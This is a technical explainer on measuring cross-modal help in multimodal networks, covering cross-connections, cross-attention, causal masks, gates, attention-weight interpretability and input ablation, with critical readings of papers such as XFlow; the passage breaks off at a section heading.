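# How to tell which modality helps another inside a multimodal neural network

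## What modality streams exchange, and what it means for one to help another

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input, such as photographs with text, or video with its soundtrack. Examples include speech recognisers that use the speaker's lips as well as the voice, and language models that answer questions about pictures. Each kind of input is a *modality*. The usual modalities are images, sound and text, but Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, use the word for any way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon, so touch and force sensors count too.

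A network that receives two modalities may not use both, and its answers alone do not show which one it relied on or which one caused an error. Researchers have therefore built methods for inspecting a network's internals to find out which modality contributes to another, at what point in the computation, and for which tasks. These methods measure different things depending on how the network passes information around and how researchers define "contributes", and both vary even among papers that use the same terms.

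In *XFlow*, Cangea, Veličković and Liò (2017) built a network that names a spoken digit from a short video of someone saying it. They recorded 15 people saying the ten digits in five ways (low, normal, loud, slow and quick), which gave them 750 clips. The video frames go through one chain of computations, and coefficients that summarise the sound's spectrum go through another. Each chain is a *stream*, and each step in it is a *layer*, which combines the numbers it receives using weights learned in training and passes the result on. The numbers that a stream holds for a clip after a given layer are its *representation* of the clip at that layer. At the end, the network joins the last representations of the two streams and computes ten probabilities from them, one per digit.

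In the simplest design, the streams meet only after each has processed its own input. Information from the picture stream, such as the lips closing just before a burst of noise, therefore arrives too late to change how the sound stream processes that noise.

### Three architectures of exchange

A *cross-connection* is a learned path that turns one stream's representation into input for another stream. The two representations seldom have the same shape, so the path has to convert them. In one version of Cangea and colleagues' design, the picture stream holds 16 maps of 40 by 30 numbers at the first crossing, while the sound stream holds a list of 128 numbers. The picture → sound path condenses the maps into 64 numbers and appends them to the list, which grows to 192. The sound → picture path expands the list into 16 extra maps and adds them to the existing 16. From that point, each stream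 computes on both sound and picture information. Training sets the conversion weights along with all the others. An engineer can delete either path and keep the other.

*Cross-attention* does the same job with a different mechanism, the one on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, patches of an image, short slices of sound) and holds one representation per token at every layer. Attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a *query* vector for each token that is to receive information, and a *key* and a *value* vector for each token that can supply it. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give

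$$\operatorname{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every query against every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the receiving token gets the average of the values, using those weights. Saying that one token "reads" another means only that the other token's value enters this average with a weight above zero.

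In cross-attention from modality A to modality B, the queries come from B and the keys and values come from A. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) built a network from such modules in *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences*. Each module's output has one row per token of B. Each row mixes values from A, and the network adds it to B's representation of that token. Passing information from B to A requires a separate module with its own weights. Language, vision and audio have six directions between them, so the network uses six modules.

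Many current multimodal language models do most of their computation in one shared network. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, a small connector network maps them into the same space as the word tokens, and a single transformer processes everything as *one sequence*, which supplies all the queries, keys and values. A stream in these models is a set of token positions. The name can mislead because, after the first layer, the positions of the question may already hold a good deal of image content. *DeepSpeed-VisualChat* (2023) lists attention over one sequence and cross-attention as the two common ways of joining vision to text. Speech recognition also uses both. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) compares six audiovisual recognisers, three of which feed sound and lip tokens into a language model as one sequence, while the other three use a decoder with cross-attention.

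### How the causal mask fixes the direction

With cross-connections and cross-attention, the wiring diagram shows which directions exist. In a single sequence every token could in principle read every other, and what decides the matter is a term that the formula above leaves out:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i,\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i.\end{cases}$$

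$M$ is the *causal mask*, which lets a token read the past and the present but not the future (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Language models use it because they learn by predicting the next word, and a position that could read the next word would have nothing left to predict. The mask adds $-\infty$ to the score of each future position, which makes its weight exactly zero. For example, if a token's scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 3 and the mask covers the third, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

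In an image, "past" and "future" mean nothing more than the order in which the tokens stand in the sequence. Suppose $m$ image tokens come first and the question follows, which is the usual arrangement. The mask then allows the following:

| Receiving token | Can read image tokens | Can read question tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image token | itself and earlier ones | none |
| Question token | all | itself and earlier ones |

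So influence can run image → text but not text → image, however many layers the model has. An image token starts out with image content only. At each layer, attention adds material only from that token and earlier image tokens, and the other sub-layers of a transformer work on each position separately. The representation of every image token at every layer therefore depends on the image alone. Changing the question from "How many cars are there?" to "What colour is the sky?" changes none of the numbers at the image positions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Seeing is Understanding* and suspect that it is one reason why such models do poorly on counting and spatial questions, where the question ought to guide what the network extracts from the picture. Experimenters can also use it to check their methods, since any measurement that finds text → image influence in such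 a model contains an error.

However, text that comes before the image, such as a system message or an earlier turn of the conversation, can influence the image tokens. When images and passages of text alternate, as in the inputs that *Looking Back and Forth* (2026) deals with, the possible direction of influence therefore differs from pair to pair. The answer comes after everything else, so it can depend on both modalities in any arrangement. Image content can reach the answer directly, when the answer's tokens attend to the image tokens, or indirectly, through the question tokens.

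If the question comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to the question but the question tokens can't attend to the image, so information still flows in only one direction. Wang and colleagues tried training on both orders, which doubled the training time and had mixed results. With the small language model Phi-3.5-Mini, the score on a test for hallucinated objects rose from 79.8 to 82.7, but the score on the general benchmark MMBench fell from 64.9 to 43.8.

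Changing the mask is the more direct remedy, and the variants differ in which tokens they let image tokens attend to. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to later text. Wang and colleagues also set $M_{ij}=0$ where $i$ is an image token and $j$ a question token, which lets information flow from text → image. After fine-tuning with this mask, they report an average gain of 6.2% over the better of two earlier mask designs, across 12 benchmarks and three language models. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to models that had been trained with the ordinary mask. Accuracy rose from 32.0 to 38.5 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, but only from 22.5 to 23.0 on the similar OCR-VQA.

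Such gains may not all come from the text. Once image tokens can read question tokens, and question tokens can read the whole image, early image patches can receive content from later ones through the question tokens. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a test of counting and spatial relations, Phi-3.5-Mini scored 45.2 with the causal mask, 54.4 with a mask that opened only image-to-image reading, and 57.8 with text → image open. Image-to-image reading alone was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, without any help from the text.

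### Three meanings of "help"

The statement "vision helps audio" can stand for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often offered for another.

The weakest is that modality A *contributes to the output*. To test it, one takes the trained network, withholds A and watches the prediction. If $P$ stands for performance, the quantity is

$$P(x_A,x_B)-P(\varnothing,x_B),$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two inputs and $\varnothing$ marks the missing one. The fall in performance, without retraining, is the network's *reliance* on A. When Cappellazzo and colleagues dropped all lip tokens from their six recognisers on clean speech, the error rates hardly moved. When they dropped the sound, errors rose by one to two orders of magnitude in most of the models. The output clearly relied on sound. Whether sound had improved anything in the lip stream is another matter, and this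 experiment is silent on it.

*Directed help*, written A → B, is the claim that information from A improves what stream B computes. Here the thing to measure is stream B itself. One might train a small classifier to name the digit from the sound stream's representation alone, and let $q_B$ be its accuracy. The quantity is then

$$q_B(\text{path } A\to B \text{ open})-q_B(\text{path } A\to B \text{ cut}),$$

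with both inputs present in both conditions. In a single-sequence transformer, attention knockout makes the cut by stopping chosen positions from reading others.

Tsai and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between a modality contributing to the output and one modality helping another. They trained networks to tell positive from negative sentiment in video reviews. A network that used only language reached 77.4% accuracy. One that processed language, vision and audio separately and joined them at the end reached 78.6%, so vision and audio contributed to the output even though no stream had received anything from another. A network that fed vision and audio into the language stream, and made its prediction from that stream, reached 80.1%. This is evidence of directed help, but comparing a single trained network with and without the path into the language stream would be a cleaner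 test than comparing networks trained separately.

In the same experiment, vision alone scored 66.4%, and a vision stream that received language and audio scored 79.7%. That is a gain of 13 points, compared with fewer than 3 for language. The vision stream had received the words, which supplied most of what the task needed, so its larger gain does not mean that it had become much better at interpreting faces. Directed help can consist of copying, and a weak receiver has more to gain from it.

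One modality can also help another without changing the network's output. In the digit network, lip information might considerably improve the sound stream, even though the final layer, which also receives the picture stream, would have given the same answer without that improvement.

The remaining claim is about history: *training with A made B's stream better*. Liang and colleagues file this under "transference", and call one form of it co-learning, in which a secondary modality shapes the representations of a primary one. To support it one needs two networks with the same design and the same B data, one of which had A during training, and one tests both on B alone:

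$$q_B^{\,\text{trained on A and B}}(x_B)-q_B^{\,\text{trained on B}}(x_B).$$

Removing inputs from a finished network cannot show whether one modality helped another during training, because any benefit is already in the weights. In the image-first language model, for example, question tokens cannot affect image tokens when the model is used. During training, however, the error on the text flows backwards along the same attention paths and adjusts the weights that process the image. Text → image help is therefore possible in this model in the training sense, but not in the directed sense.

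### The task decides, and the effect can be negative

These quantities depend on the task and the data as well as the network. Suppose we keep the clips of people saying digits and change only the task. The network needs the sound to judge the pitch of the voice, and the picture to name the colour of the speaker's shirt. It needs both to decide whether someone has dubbed the clip with another person's voice, because neither the voice nor the face alone shows whether the two belong together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) gives a less artificial example of needing both, which is sarcasm that shows only in the clash between a speaker's words and tone.

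Even for a fixed task, the balance between modalities changes with the quality of the input. Cappellazzo and colleagues computed the share of influence on each predicted word that came from sound. For most of the recognisers they tested, it was 63 to 73% on clean speech and 39 to 46% when the noise had ten times the power of the speech, so these models relied mainly on sound only in the first case. One model, Auto-AVSR, stayed at about 57% throughout, which they attribute to its merging the streams with fixed weights.

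A modality can also do harm in each of the three senses. Adding A can make the output less accurate. An open path A → B can carry noise, or content from the wrong speaker, into a stream that would have done better without it. Training with A can leave B's stream worse than training on B alone would have. Cappellazzo and colleagues describe a mechanism for this last harm. Sound is easier to learn from than lip movements, so in joint training the network comes to depend on sound early, and the part that processes the lips receives only weak corrections. Consistent with this, the four recognisers trained only on sound and lips together failed almost completely on lips alone, while the two also trained on lip-reading as a separate task did better. But lips without sound were also an unfamiliar input for the first four, so the comparison does not establish that this mechanism caused their failure.

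Harm is easy to overlook in common summary figures. A single token's influence can be negative, meaning that its presence made the predicted word less probable. The shares of 63 to 73% and 39 to 46% are calculated from absolute values, so a sound token that lowered the predicted word's probability counts as much as one that raised it.

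## Looking directly at the exchanged representations: cross-connections, gates and attention maps

The most direct way to find out what one stream gives another is to look at what passes between them. Some networks have a component that does nothing but transfer information between streams, and anyone who runs the network can record its output. A cross-connection produces a vector that can be plotted, a gate produces numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each modality gets through, and cross-attention produces a table of weights. These outputs are mostly signs of something weaker than one modality helping another, though researchers have read all of them as signs of such help. The difference becomes clear only from the details of the experiments.

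### From colour channels to sound and pictures

The cross-connections of XFlow, the network for spoken digits, come from an image classifier. In *X-CNN*, Veličković, Wang and colleagues (2016) split each photograph into a brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V, and gave each channel a small convolutional network. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and each kernel produces a map of where its pattern occurs. After every pooling step, which shrinks the maps by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, the three networks exchanged maps through a 1 × 1 convolution. Each outgoing map was therefore a weighted sum of the incoming maps at each position. Brightness and colour are hardly separate modalities, but the wiring is the same as in XFlow. The maps all had the same height and width, so the networks could exchange them without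 reshaping.

The aim was to do better with little training data. With 5% of the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the simpler of two designs raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.8%. With all 50,000 images, the difference shrank to 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and so fewer examples of each, the deeper design still gained 2.4 points on the full set. Veličković and colleagues kept the number of weights close to the baseline's (2.72 million against 2.75 million in the deeper design), so size does not explain the gain. But splitting the channels into separate streams might explain it, because the baseline was a single network that received all three channels together. They did not test three separate streams that exchange nothing.

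They also inspected the connections. A coloured chart of the weights showed every outgoing map mixing many incoming ones, with positive and negative signs, which they took as evidence that the connections filter and combine features. But the network starts training from random weights of both signs, so a chart of an untrained connection would show mixing too. Their other inspection is more informative. For a chosen outgoing map, they started from an image of pure noise $I$ and adjusted its pixels step by step to maximise

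$$\Sigma(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert^2,$$

where $\Sigma(I)$ is how strongly the map responds and the second term keeps the pixel values small. The result is a picture of the pattern to which the connection responds most. Connections leaving the brightness stream responded to finer stripes than those leaving the colour streams. Veličković and colleagues compared this with human vision, which also resolves finer detail in brightness than in colour. That tells us what kind of detail leaves the brightness stream. Whether the colour streams did anything useful with fine stripes is a separate matter, and no picture of the connection's favourite pattern can settle it.

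### XFlow's connections, layer by layer

Cangea and colleagues extended the design to streams whose representations have different shapes. Their simpler network averages the video frames and sound coefficients of a clip over time, because it can only take inputs of a fixed size. It then processes them in two blocks, with an exchange after each:

| | What the streams hold | Picture → sound | Sound → picture |
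|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 16 maps of 40 × 30; 128 numbers | 1 × 1 convolution, then a layer with 64 outputs | layer with 759 outputs, then 16 maps of 40 × 30 |
| Second exchange | 32 maps of 20 × 15; 128 numbers | 1 × 1 convolution, then a layer with 128 outputs | layer with 204 outputs, then 32 maps of 20 × 15 |

The network turns maps into a list by writing out their values in a row. Turning a list into a map requires a *deconvolution*. The 759 numbers fill a grid of 33 by 23. The network places a copy of a learned 8 by 8 pattern at each grid point, scaled by the number there, and adds up the overlapping copies, which together cover 40 by 30 positions. The second exchange works the same way with a 17 by 12 grid and a 4 by 4 pattern.

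The first of the two picture → sound connections feeds the next layer of the sound stream. No sound layer remains after the second, so its 128 numbers go straight to the point where the network joins the outputs of both streams.

Besides these inner connections, XFlow has *residual* connections, which carry the raw input of one modality into the other stream. In the sound → picture direction, let $H_d$ be the picture maps at depth $d$, $h_d$ the sound representation at that depth and $x_{\text{in}}$ the raw sound coefficients. The picture stream then continues with

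$$\Big[\,H_d+R(W_{\text{res}}\,x_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{res}})*K_{\text{res}}\;,\;\;R(W_{\text{xcon}}\,h_d+b_{\text{xcon}})*K_{\text{xcon}}\Big],$$

where $R$ arranges a list into a grid, $*$ stands for the deconvolution, $W$, $b$ and $K$ are learned, and the comma means that the network stacks the two sets of maps. The residual part adds to the existing maps, while the inner connection supplies extra ones. In the other direction, as a poster by Cangea and colleagues shows, a residual connection pools the raw picture, writes it out as a list and passes it through one layer. Their reason for including these paths was that raw input can correct for damage that a stream's own processing has done.

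The second network avoids the averaging. It takes one video frame at a time, together with the 26 sound coefficients for that moment, and applies the same small pair of connected streams to every frame. It feeds the results to a recurrent layer, which keeps a running memory of the clip. The memory's final 64 numbers go to the classifier.

### The accuracy figures

Cangea and colleagues tested both networks on three collections. AVletters has 780 clips of ten people saying each letter of the alphabet three times. CUAVE has 36 people saying each digit five times, and Digits is their own set of 750 clips. They always tested on people who had been absent from training. They also trained versions with only one kind of connection. The percentages of correct answers were:

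| Network and data | No connections | Both kinds | Residual only | Inner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, AVletters | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| Averaging, Digits | 78.3 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 80.1 |
| Averaging, CUAVE | 90.3 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Recurrent, AVletters | 78.1 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Recurrent, Digits | 88.7 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 94.1 |
| Recurrent, CUAVE | 96.9 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 |

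The headline results of the 2019 revision are that cross-modal connections raise the recurrent network from 78.1% to 89.6% on AVletters and from 88.7% to 96.8% on Digits. Both higher figures come from the "residual only" column, as do the headline figures for the recurrent network on CUAVE and the averaging network on Digits. In these four of the six headline results, the winning network had no inner connections, so each stream received only the other's raw input and nothing the other had computed. Cangea and colleagues acknowledge that it may be easier for a network to learn its own way of processing raw data than to work with another stream's intermediate features. These four results are evidence for giving each stream a second input, but rather weak evidence for exchanging representations. On AVletters, inner connections alone left the averaging network 2.5 points worse than having none.

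The statistical tests in the 2019 revision seem to belong to different scores from the ones printed beside them. The poster reports 85.6% for the recurrent network on AVletters with a p-value of 0.02, as does Cangea (2018), *1D ↔ 2D Cross-modality for deep audiovisual classification*, a talk to her research group. The 2019 revision prints the same p-value beside 89.6%. The recurrent results on Digits and CUAVE follow the same pattern. Most likely, the tests compared the baseline with the full network, and Cangea and colleagues later replaced the full network's score with the best variant's without running a new test. Picking the best of three variants by test score also inflates the result somewhat, as does keeping the best of five training runs per test group, which they did for some of the larger models on AVletters and Digits.

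Connections of some kind do still seem to help with this task. With both kinds, the recurrent network gains 7.5 points on AVletters and 4.3 on Digits. A third design, which appears only in Cangea's talk and takes the sound as a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), rose from 66.7% to 70.4% on Digits. But on the standard split of AVletters, the best earlier system scored 83.4%, the recurrent network without connections 91.5% and the one with them 94.6%, so most of the advance over earlier work came from the basic network.

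### Which direction did the helping?

Every column in that table except the first contains paths in both directions. Removing either the inner or the residual connections removes picture → sound and sound → picture paths together. The same figures could therefore arise if all the help went from sound to picture, or if it all went from picture to sound. Separating these cases would take one version of the network with only picture → sound paths and another with only sound → picture paths, both of which the architecture easily allows. Even then, final accuracy would measure the combined output of both streams, not how much either one was helped by the other.

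The size of the networks raises a further doubt. Unlike X-CNN, XFlow did not hold the number of weights constant:

| | Without connections | With connections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, AVletters | 2.74 million | 8.85 million | 3.2 |
| Averaging, Digits and CUAVE | 5.66 million | 17.76 million | 3.1 |
| Recurrent, AVletters | 0.35 million | 1.39 million | 3.9 |
| Recurrent, Digits and CUAVE | 0.72 million | 2.97 million | 4.1 |

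There is some evidence that the improvement did not come merely from adding weights. On Digits the recurrent network without connections, with 0.72 million weights, beat the connected averaging network with 17.76 million, so accuracy on this small collection does not simply follow size. More weights also make it easier to memorise a few hundred training clips, and Cangea and colleagues had to switch off a larger share of values at random during training to counteract this. For a clean control, one could train a network of identical size with the same connections and change only what they carry. Each connection could carry a stream's own input back to itself, or the sound connection could always carry the sound of some other clip. If accuracy stayed at the connected network's level, the other modality would have contributed nothing through those paths.

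The averaging network gained 8.4 points on Digits but only 0.9 on AVletters, a gain far from statistically significant. Cangea and colleagues attribute the small gain to the preparation of AVletters, where they had to average sound and video over windows of different lengths, so the two probably no longer lined up in time. If that is right, the connections help when a stream can match a sound to the mouth shape that produced it. The recurrent network, which does no averaging, gained 7.5 points on AVletters, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two networks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

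### Clusters at one connection

To see what the picture-to-sound connections carried, Cangea and colleagues ran 150 clips, one per person and digit, through a trained averaging network. They plotted each connection's outputs in two dimensions using t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). Outputs from the second connection formed a cluster for each digit, with a few outliers, while those from the first formed no visible clusters. They attribute this to the earlier features being too primitive to tell ten classes apart.

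How much this can prove depends on how t-SNE draws its maps. For points $x_i$ in the original space, it first computes how likely $x_i$ would be to pick $x_j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

It averages the two directions into one value $p_{ij}$ per pair and scales these to sum to one. For the points $y_i$ on the plane it computes similar values,

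$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}},$$

and then moves the points to make $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as it can. This sum grows most when close neighbours end up far apart, so the map tries hardest to keep neighbours together. The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded the surroundings of each point are, which evens out dense and sparse regions. One can therefore trust a t-SNE plot to some degree about who is near whom. The gaps between clusters and their sizes mean little.

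The clusters at the second connection suggest that its output differs by digit, but we would expect this of the picture stream even without the connection. The network learned to name digits, and the later layers of a classifier tend to sort their inputs by class whether or not another stream receives the result. The picture stream of the network without connections may well show the same clusters at the same depth, which would be easy to check. The clusters may also reflect memorisation, because each round of cross-validation on Digits held out only one of the fifteen people. If the network came from one of these rounds, it was trained on the other fourteen people's clips.

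The connection's position is a bigger problem. The second picture → sound connection goes directly to the merging point, so no part of the sound stream uses its output. Class information there could improve the final answer but not the sound stream's own processing. Of the inner connections, only the first could improve that processing, and it is the one without clusters.

The first connection may still carry useful information even though its outputs don't form clusters. The 150 clips come from 15 different faces, and if differences between faces dominate the output, t-SNE will put the same person's clips together even when a smaller, consistent component distinguishes the digits. Information about a lip closing might also help the sound stream without sorting the clips into ten groups. A more informative test than the plot would be to find, for each clip, the most similar output from a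 different person, and count how often the digits match. Chance would give 10%, and one could compare the result between the two connections and with an untrained network.

### Changes that survive the crossing

In the other direction, sound → picture, Cangea and colleagues looked at the first residual connection of the recurrent network, which turns the 26 sound coefficients of each frame into images. They measured how much the sound changed from one frame to the next, and how much the connection's output changed:

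$$\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert f(x_t)-f(x_{t-1})\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the connection. They plotted both quantities over time for six of its kernels, with one clip each. The curves rose and fell together, and they concluded that the connection conveys useful information by preserving the dynamics of the sound.

One can work out what an untrained connection would do. By the residual formula, $f(x)=R(Wx+b)*K$, and for two successive frames

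$$f(x_t)-f(x_{t-1})=R\big(W(x_t-x_{t-1})\big)*K .$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving a linear function of the change in the sound, so the output stays constant when the sound does, and doubling the change in the sound doubles the change in the output. If $W$ has $m$ rows and its entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then $\lVert W(x_t-x_{t-1})\rVert^2$ is on average $ms^2\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert^2$, with a typical relative deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$. The first inner connection of the recurrent network uses 375 rows, which gives a deviation of about 7%. The deconvolution loosens the relation somewhat, since it strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Large changes in the sound will still produce large changes in the images, so even a random connection gives two curves that rise and fall together.

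The actual connections may differ slightly from this formula. Cangea mentions that they use an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned factor $\alpha$, so the constant $b$ no longer cancels exactly. But if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each value changes by at least $\alpha$ times as much as it would without the activation function, and the curves still broadly follow each other.

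Cangea and colleagues expect that the images, which looked structured, would have looked like white noise without training, but they show no image from an untrained network. Part of the structure could also come from $b$, which adds the same pattern to the output whatever the sound is, so one would have to subtract the average image before attributing the structure to the sound. Even a connection that preserves everything in the sound might be useless to its receiver, since a plain copy would preserve the background noise as faithfully as the speech.

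In the abstract of the 2020 journal version of XFlow, Cangea and colleagues seem to make a stronger claim, that their analysis reveals the "compatibility" of the learned representations with an intermediate representation of a lip-reading network. They give no measure or figure for this in the abstract, and the body of the 2019 revision contains no such comparison. A good match would at least make it likely that a path carries information about the shape of the mouth, but a further test would be needed to show what the receiving stream does with it.

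### Gates

A *gate* seems to avoid the trouble of interpreting hundreds of numbers, because the network itself computes how much of each modality to let through. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, built such a unit to predict the genres of a film from its poster and a summary of its plot. With image features $x_v$ and text features $x_t$, the unit computes

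$$h_v=\tanh(W_vx_v),\qquad h_t=\tanh(W_tx_t),\qquad z=\sigma(W_z[x_v,x_t]),$$

$$h=z*h_v+(1-z)*h_t .$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry, so each entry of $h$ has its own gate. An entry comes from the poster alone when $z=1$ and from the plot alone when $z=0$. Because $z$ depends on the input, the balance can differ from film to film. They trained and tested on 25,959 films, with plot summaries averaging 92.5 words. They report that the gated network beat both single-modality networks and other ways of combining the two modalities, on a score averaged over genres with rare and common genres weighted equally.

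Averaging $z$ over many films can give a misleading estimate of the poster's share in the prediction. The poster contributes $zh_v$ to an entry, so the size of $h_v$ matters as much as the gate. If $z=0.8$, $h_v=0.1$ and $h_t=-0.9$, the poster contributes 0.08 and the plot $-0.18$, which is more than twice as large in magnitude, even though the gate gives the poster more weight. The later layers might also give this entry no weight, in which case neither contribution affects the predicted genre.

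Text can also act through the gate itself. The effect of a small change in the text features on one entry is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}=(1-z)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}+(h_v-h_t)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t}.$$

The second term is the text's influence on how much of the poster passes through the gate. Suppose the word "animated" in a summary makes the network open the gate for the poster, where the drawing style identifies a children's film. The gate would then correctly record heavy use of the image, but the text would have caused it. One could call this text helping vision in a loose sense, since the text selects which visual features count. It does not improve the visual features themselves, because $h_v$ depends only on the poster.

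In the two-modality version, the two shares also have to sum to one. Arevalo and colleagues note that their general version has a separate gate for each modality, and that tying the gates together reduces the number of weights and forces a trade-off between the modalities. A tied gate cannot represent that a genre needs both inputs or that neither is informative. When either the poster or the plot is enough to identify the genre, many gate settings give the right answer, and which one a network learns may depend on chance during training.

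### Maps of cross-modal attention

Attention weights are the most widely used of these readouts, partly because each weight is tied to specific positions in the inputs. In the sentiment network of Tsai and colleagues, the weights of the vision → language module form a table with a row for each word token and a column for each moment of the video. Each direction has its own module, so it is clear which modality receives information from the other, unlike in XFlow's ablation. The network also doesn't need words and video frames to be aligned beforehand.

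The design also makes the tables easier to read than most. Each module draws repeatedly on the low-level features of the source modality, so even in the upper layers a column still stands for roughly one moment of the video. In a single-sequence transformer, by contrast, a high weight on the position of the word "car" may retrieve image content that this position picked up in earlier layers.

But the attention table cannot show that vision contributes nothing. Each row sums to one, so each word distributes its whole weight over the video even if all the frames are blank. A network could suppress the module's output by shrinking the value vectors, and the table would look just as structured. This is consistent with Tsai and colleagues' experiments, in which language gained fewer than 3 points from the other modalities although every word attended to them.

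In *Behind the Scene* (2020), Cao and colleagues studied pre-trained models of images and text by examining their attention *heads*, each of which computes its own attention table within a transformer layer. They concluded that the models tended to attend to text more than to images, and that a subset of heads specialised in connecting the two. The second finding helps locate where an exchange might take place. The first needs more care, because there is no neutral way to turn attention weights into one number per modality. A modality's total weight depends on how many tokens it has. With 500 image tokens and 20 question tokens, perfectly even attention puts 96% of the weight on the image. Averaging per token removes this effect, but makes a modality that concentrates its information in a few tokens look unimportant.

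### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In 2019, researchers working on text began to openly dispute whether attention weights explain anything. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they usually don't. They studied recurrent networks that weighted the words of a text by attention and then classified the text or answered a question. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the change in the prediction after deleting the word. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They reasoned that if the network would have given the same answer while attending to other words, one cannot say that it gave the answer because of the words it attended to.

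For images, a count of equations makes the second finding unsurprising. Let a token read $n$ image tokens with weights $\alpha_j$ and value vectors $v_j$ of length $d$. A change $\delta_j$ in the weights leaves the result exactly the same whenever

$$\sum_j\delta_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j=0 .$$

These are $d+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. With 500 image tokens and value vectors of length 64, the weights can move in at least 435 independent directions without affecting what the token receives. The weights must stay positive, which limits how far they can move, but a heat map drawn over the image could still change visibly.

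Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights freely for each text, after the fact. In a working network, the weights come from the same learned computation as everything else, and they can still be relevant even if other weights would have produced the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to reach the same predictions with different weights, which is a harder requirement. A simpler model that saw each word without its context did better with the original weights than with the manipulated ones, so attention had captured real information about the words. On some of the datasets, a network with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one with learned attention. Learned attention adds little on such datasets, so they are not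 much use for testing whether it explains a network's predictions.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without being the only one or an accurate account of the computation. Only accuracy about the computation matters for telling which modality helps another. Their reply shows that attention weights can carry information about the importance of words, but not that a particular large weight had a large effect.

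In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the network changed its decision. They often had to remove a large share of the weights. When they ranked the weights using gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to each weight, removing a smaller set was usually enough to change the decision. High attention was thus only loosely related to importance.

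Including the value vectors partly solves this problem. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Goro Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert\alpha_j v_j\rVert$ after the layer's output transformation, instead of $\alpha_j$ alone. In the language model BERT, they found that the large weights on separator tokens were mostly paired with very short vectors, so these tokens contributed little despite the attention they received. Audiovisual models have similar tokens, known as attention sinks. Applied to cross-modal attention, the measure would reveal a module that spreads its weight over the video but passes on almost nothing. It still doesn't show whether a contribution helps, because a long vector may push the prediction in the wrong direction.

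An attention map also covers only one step, while image content in a language model can take several. Suppose a question token takes 80% of its weight from the image in an early layer, and the answer token later puts 90% of its weight on that question token and 5% directly on the image. The later attention map makes the answer look almost independent of the image, but multiplying the weights along the indirect path gives 72%. This calculation assumes that the question token passes on what it received unchanged. In fact, the token also keeps its own earlier representation, and the layers in between transform both. Depending on those transformations, the answer may rely on the image almost entirely or not at all.

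## Withholding one modality from the input and measuring the loss

*Input ablation* measures how much a trained network's prediction depends on a modality, which attention weights and gates do not. It removes the modality from the input and records the loss. If the prediction is the network's final answer, the result measures how much the network relies on that modality. If the network instead predicts something about modality B, and does so worse without modality A, the result comes much closer to showing that A helps B.

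### Words without the picture, pictures without the words

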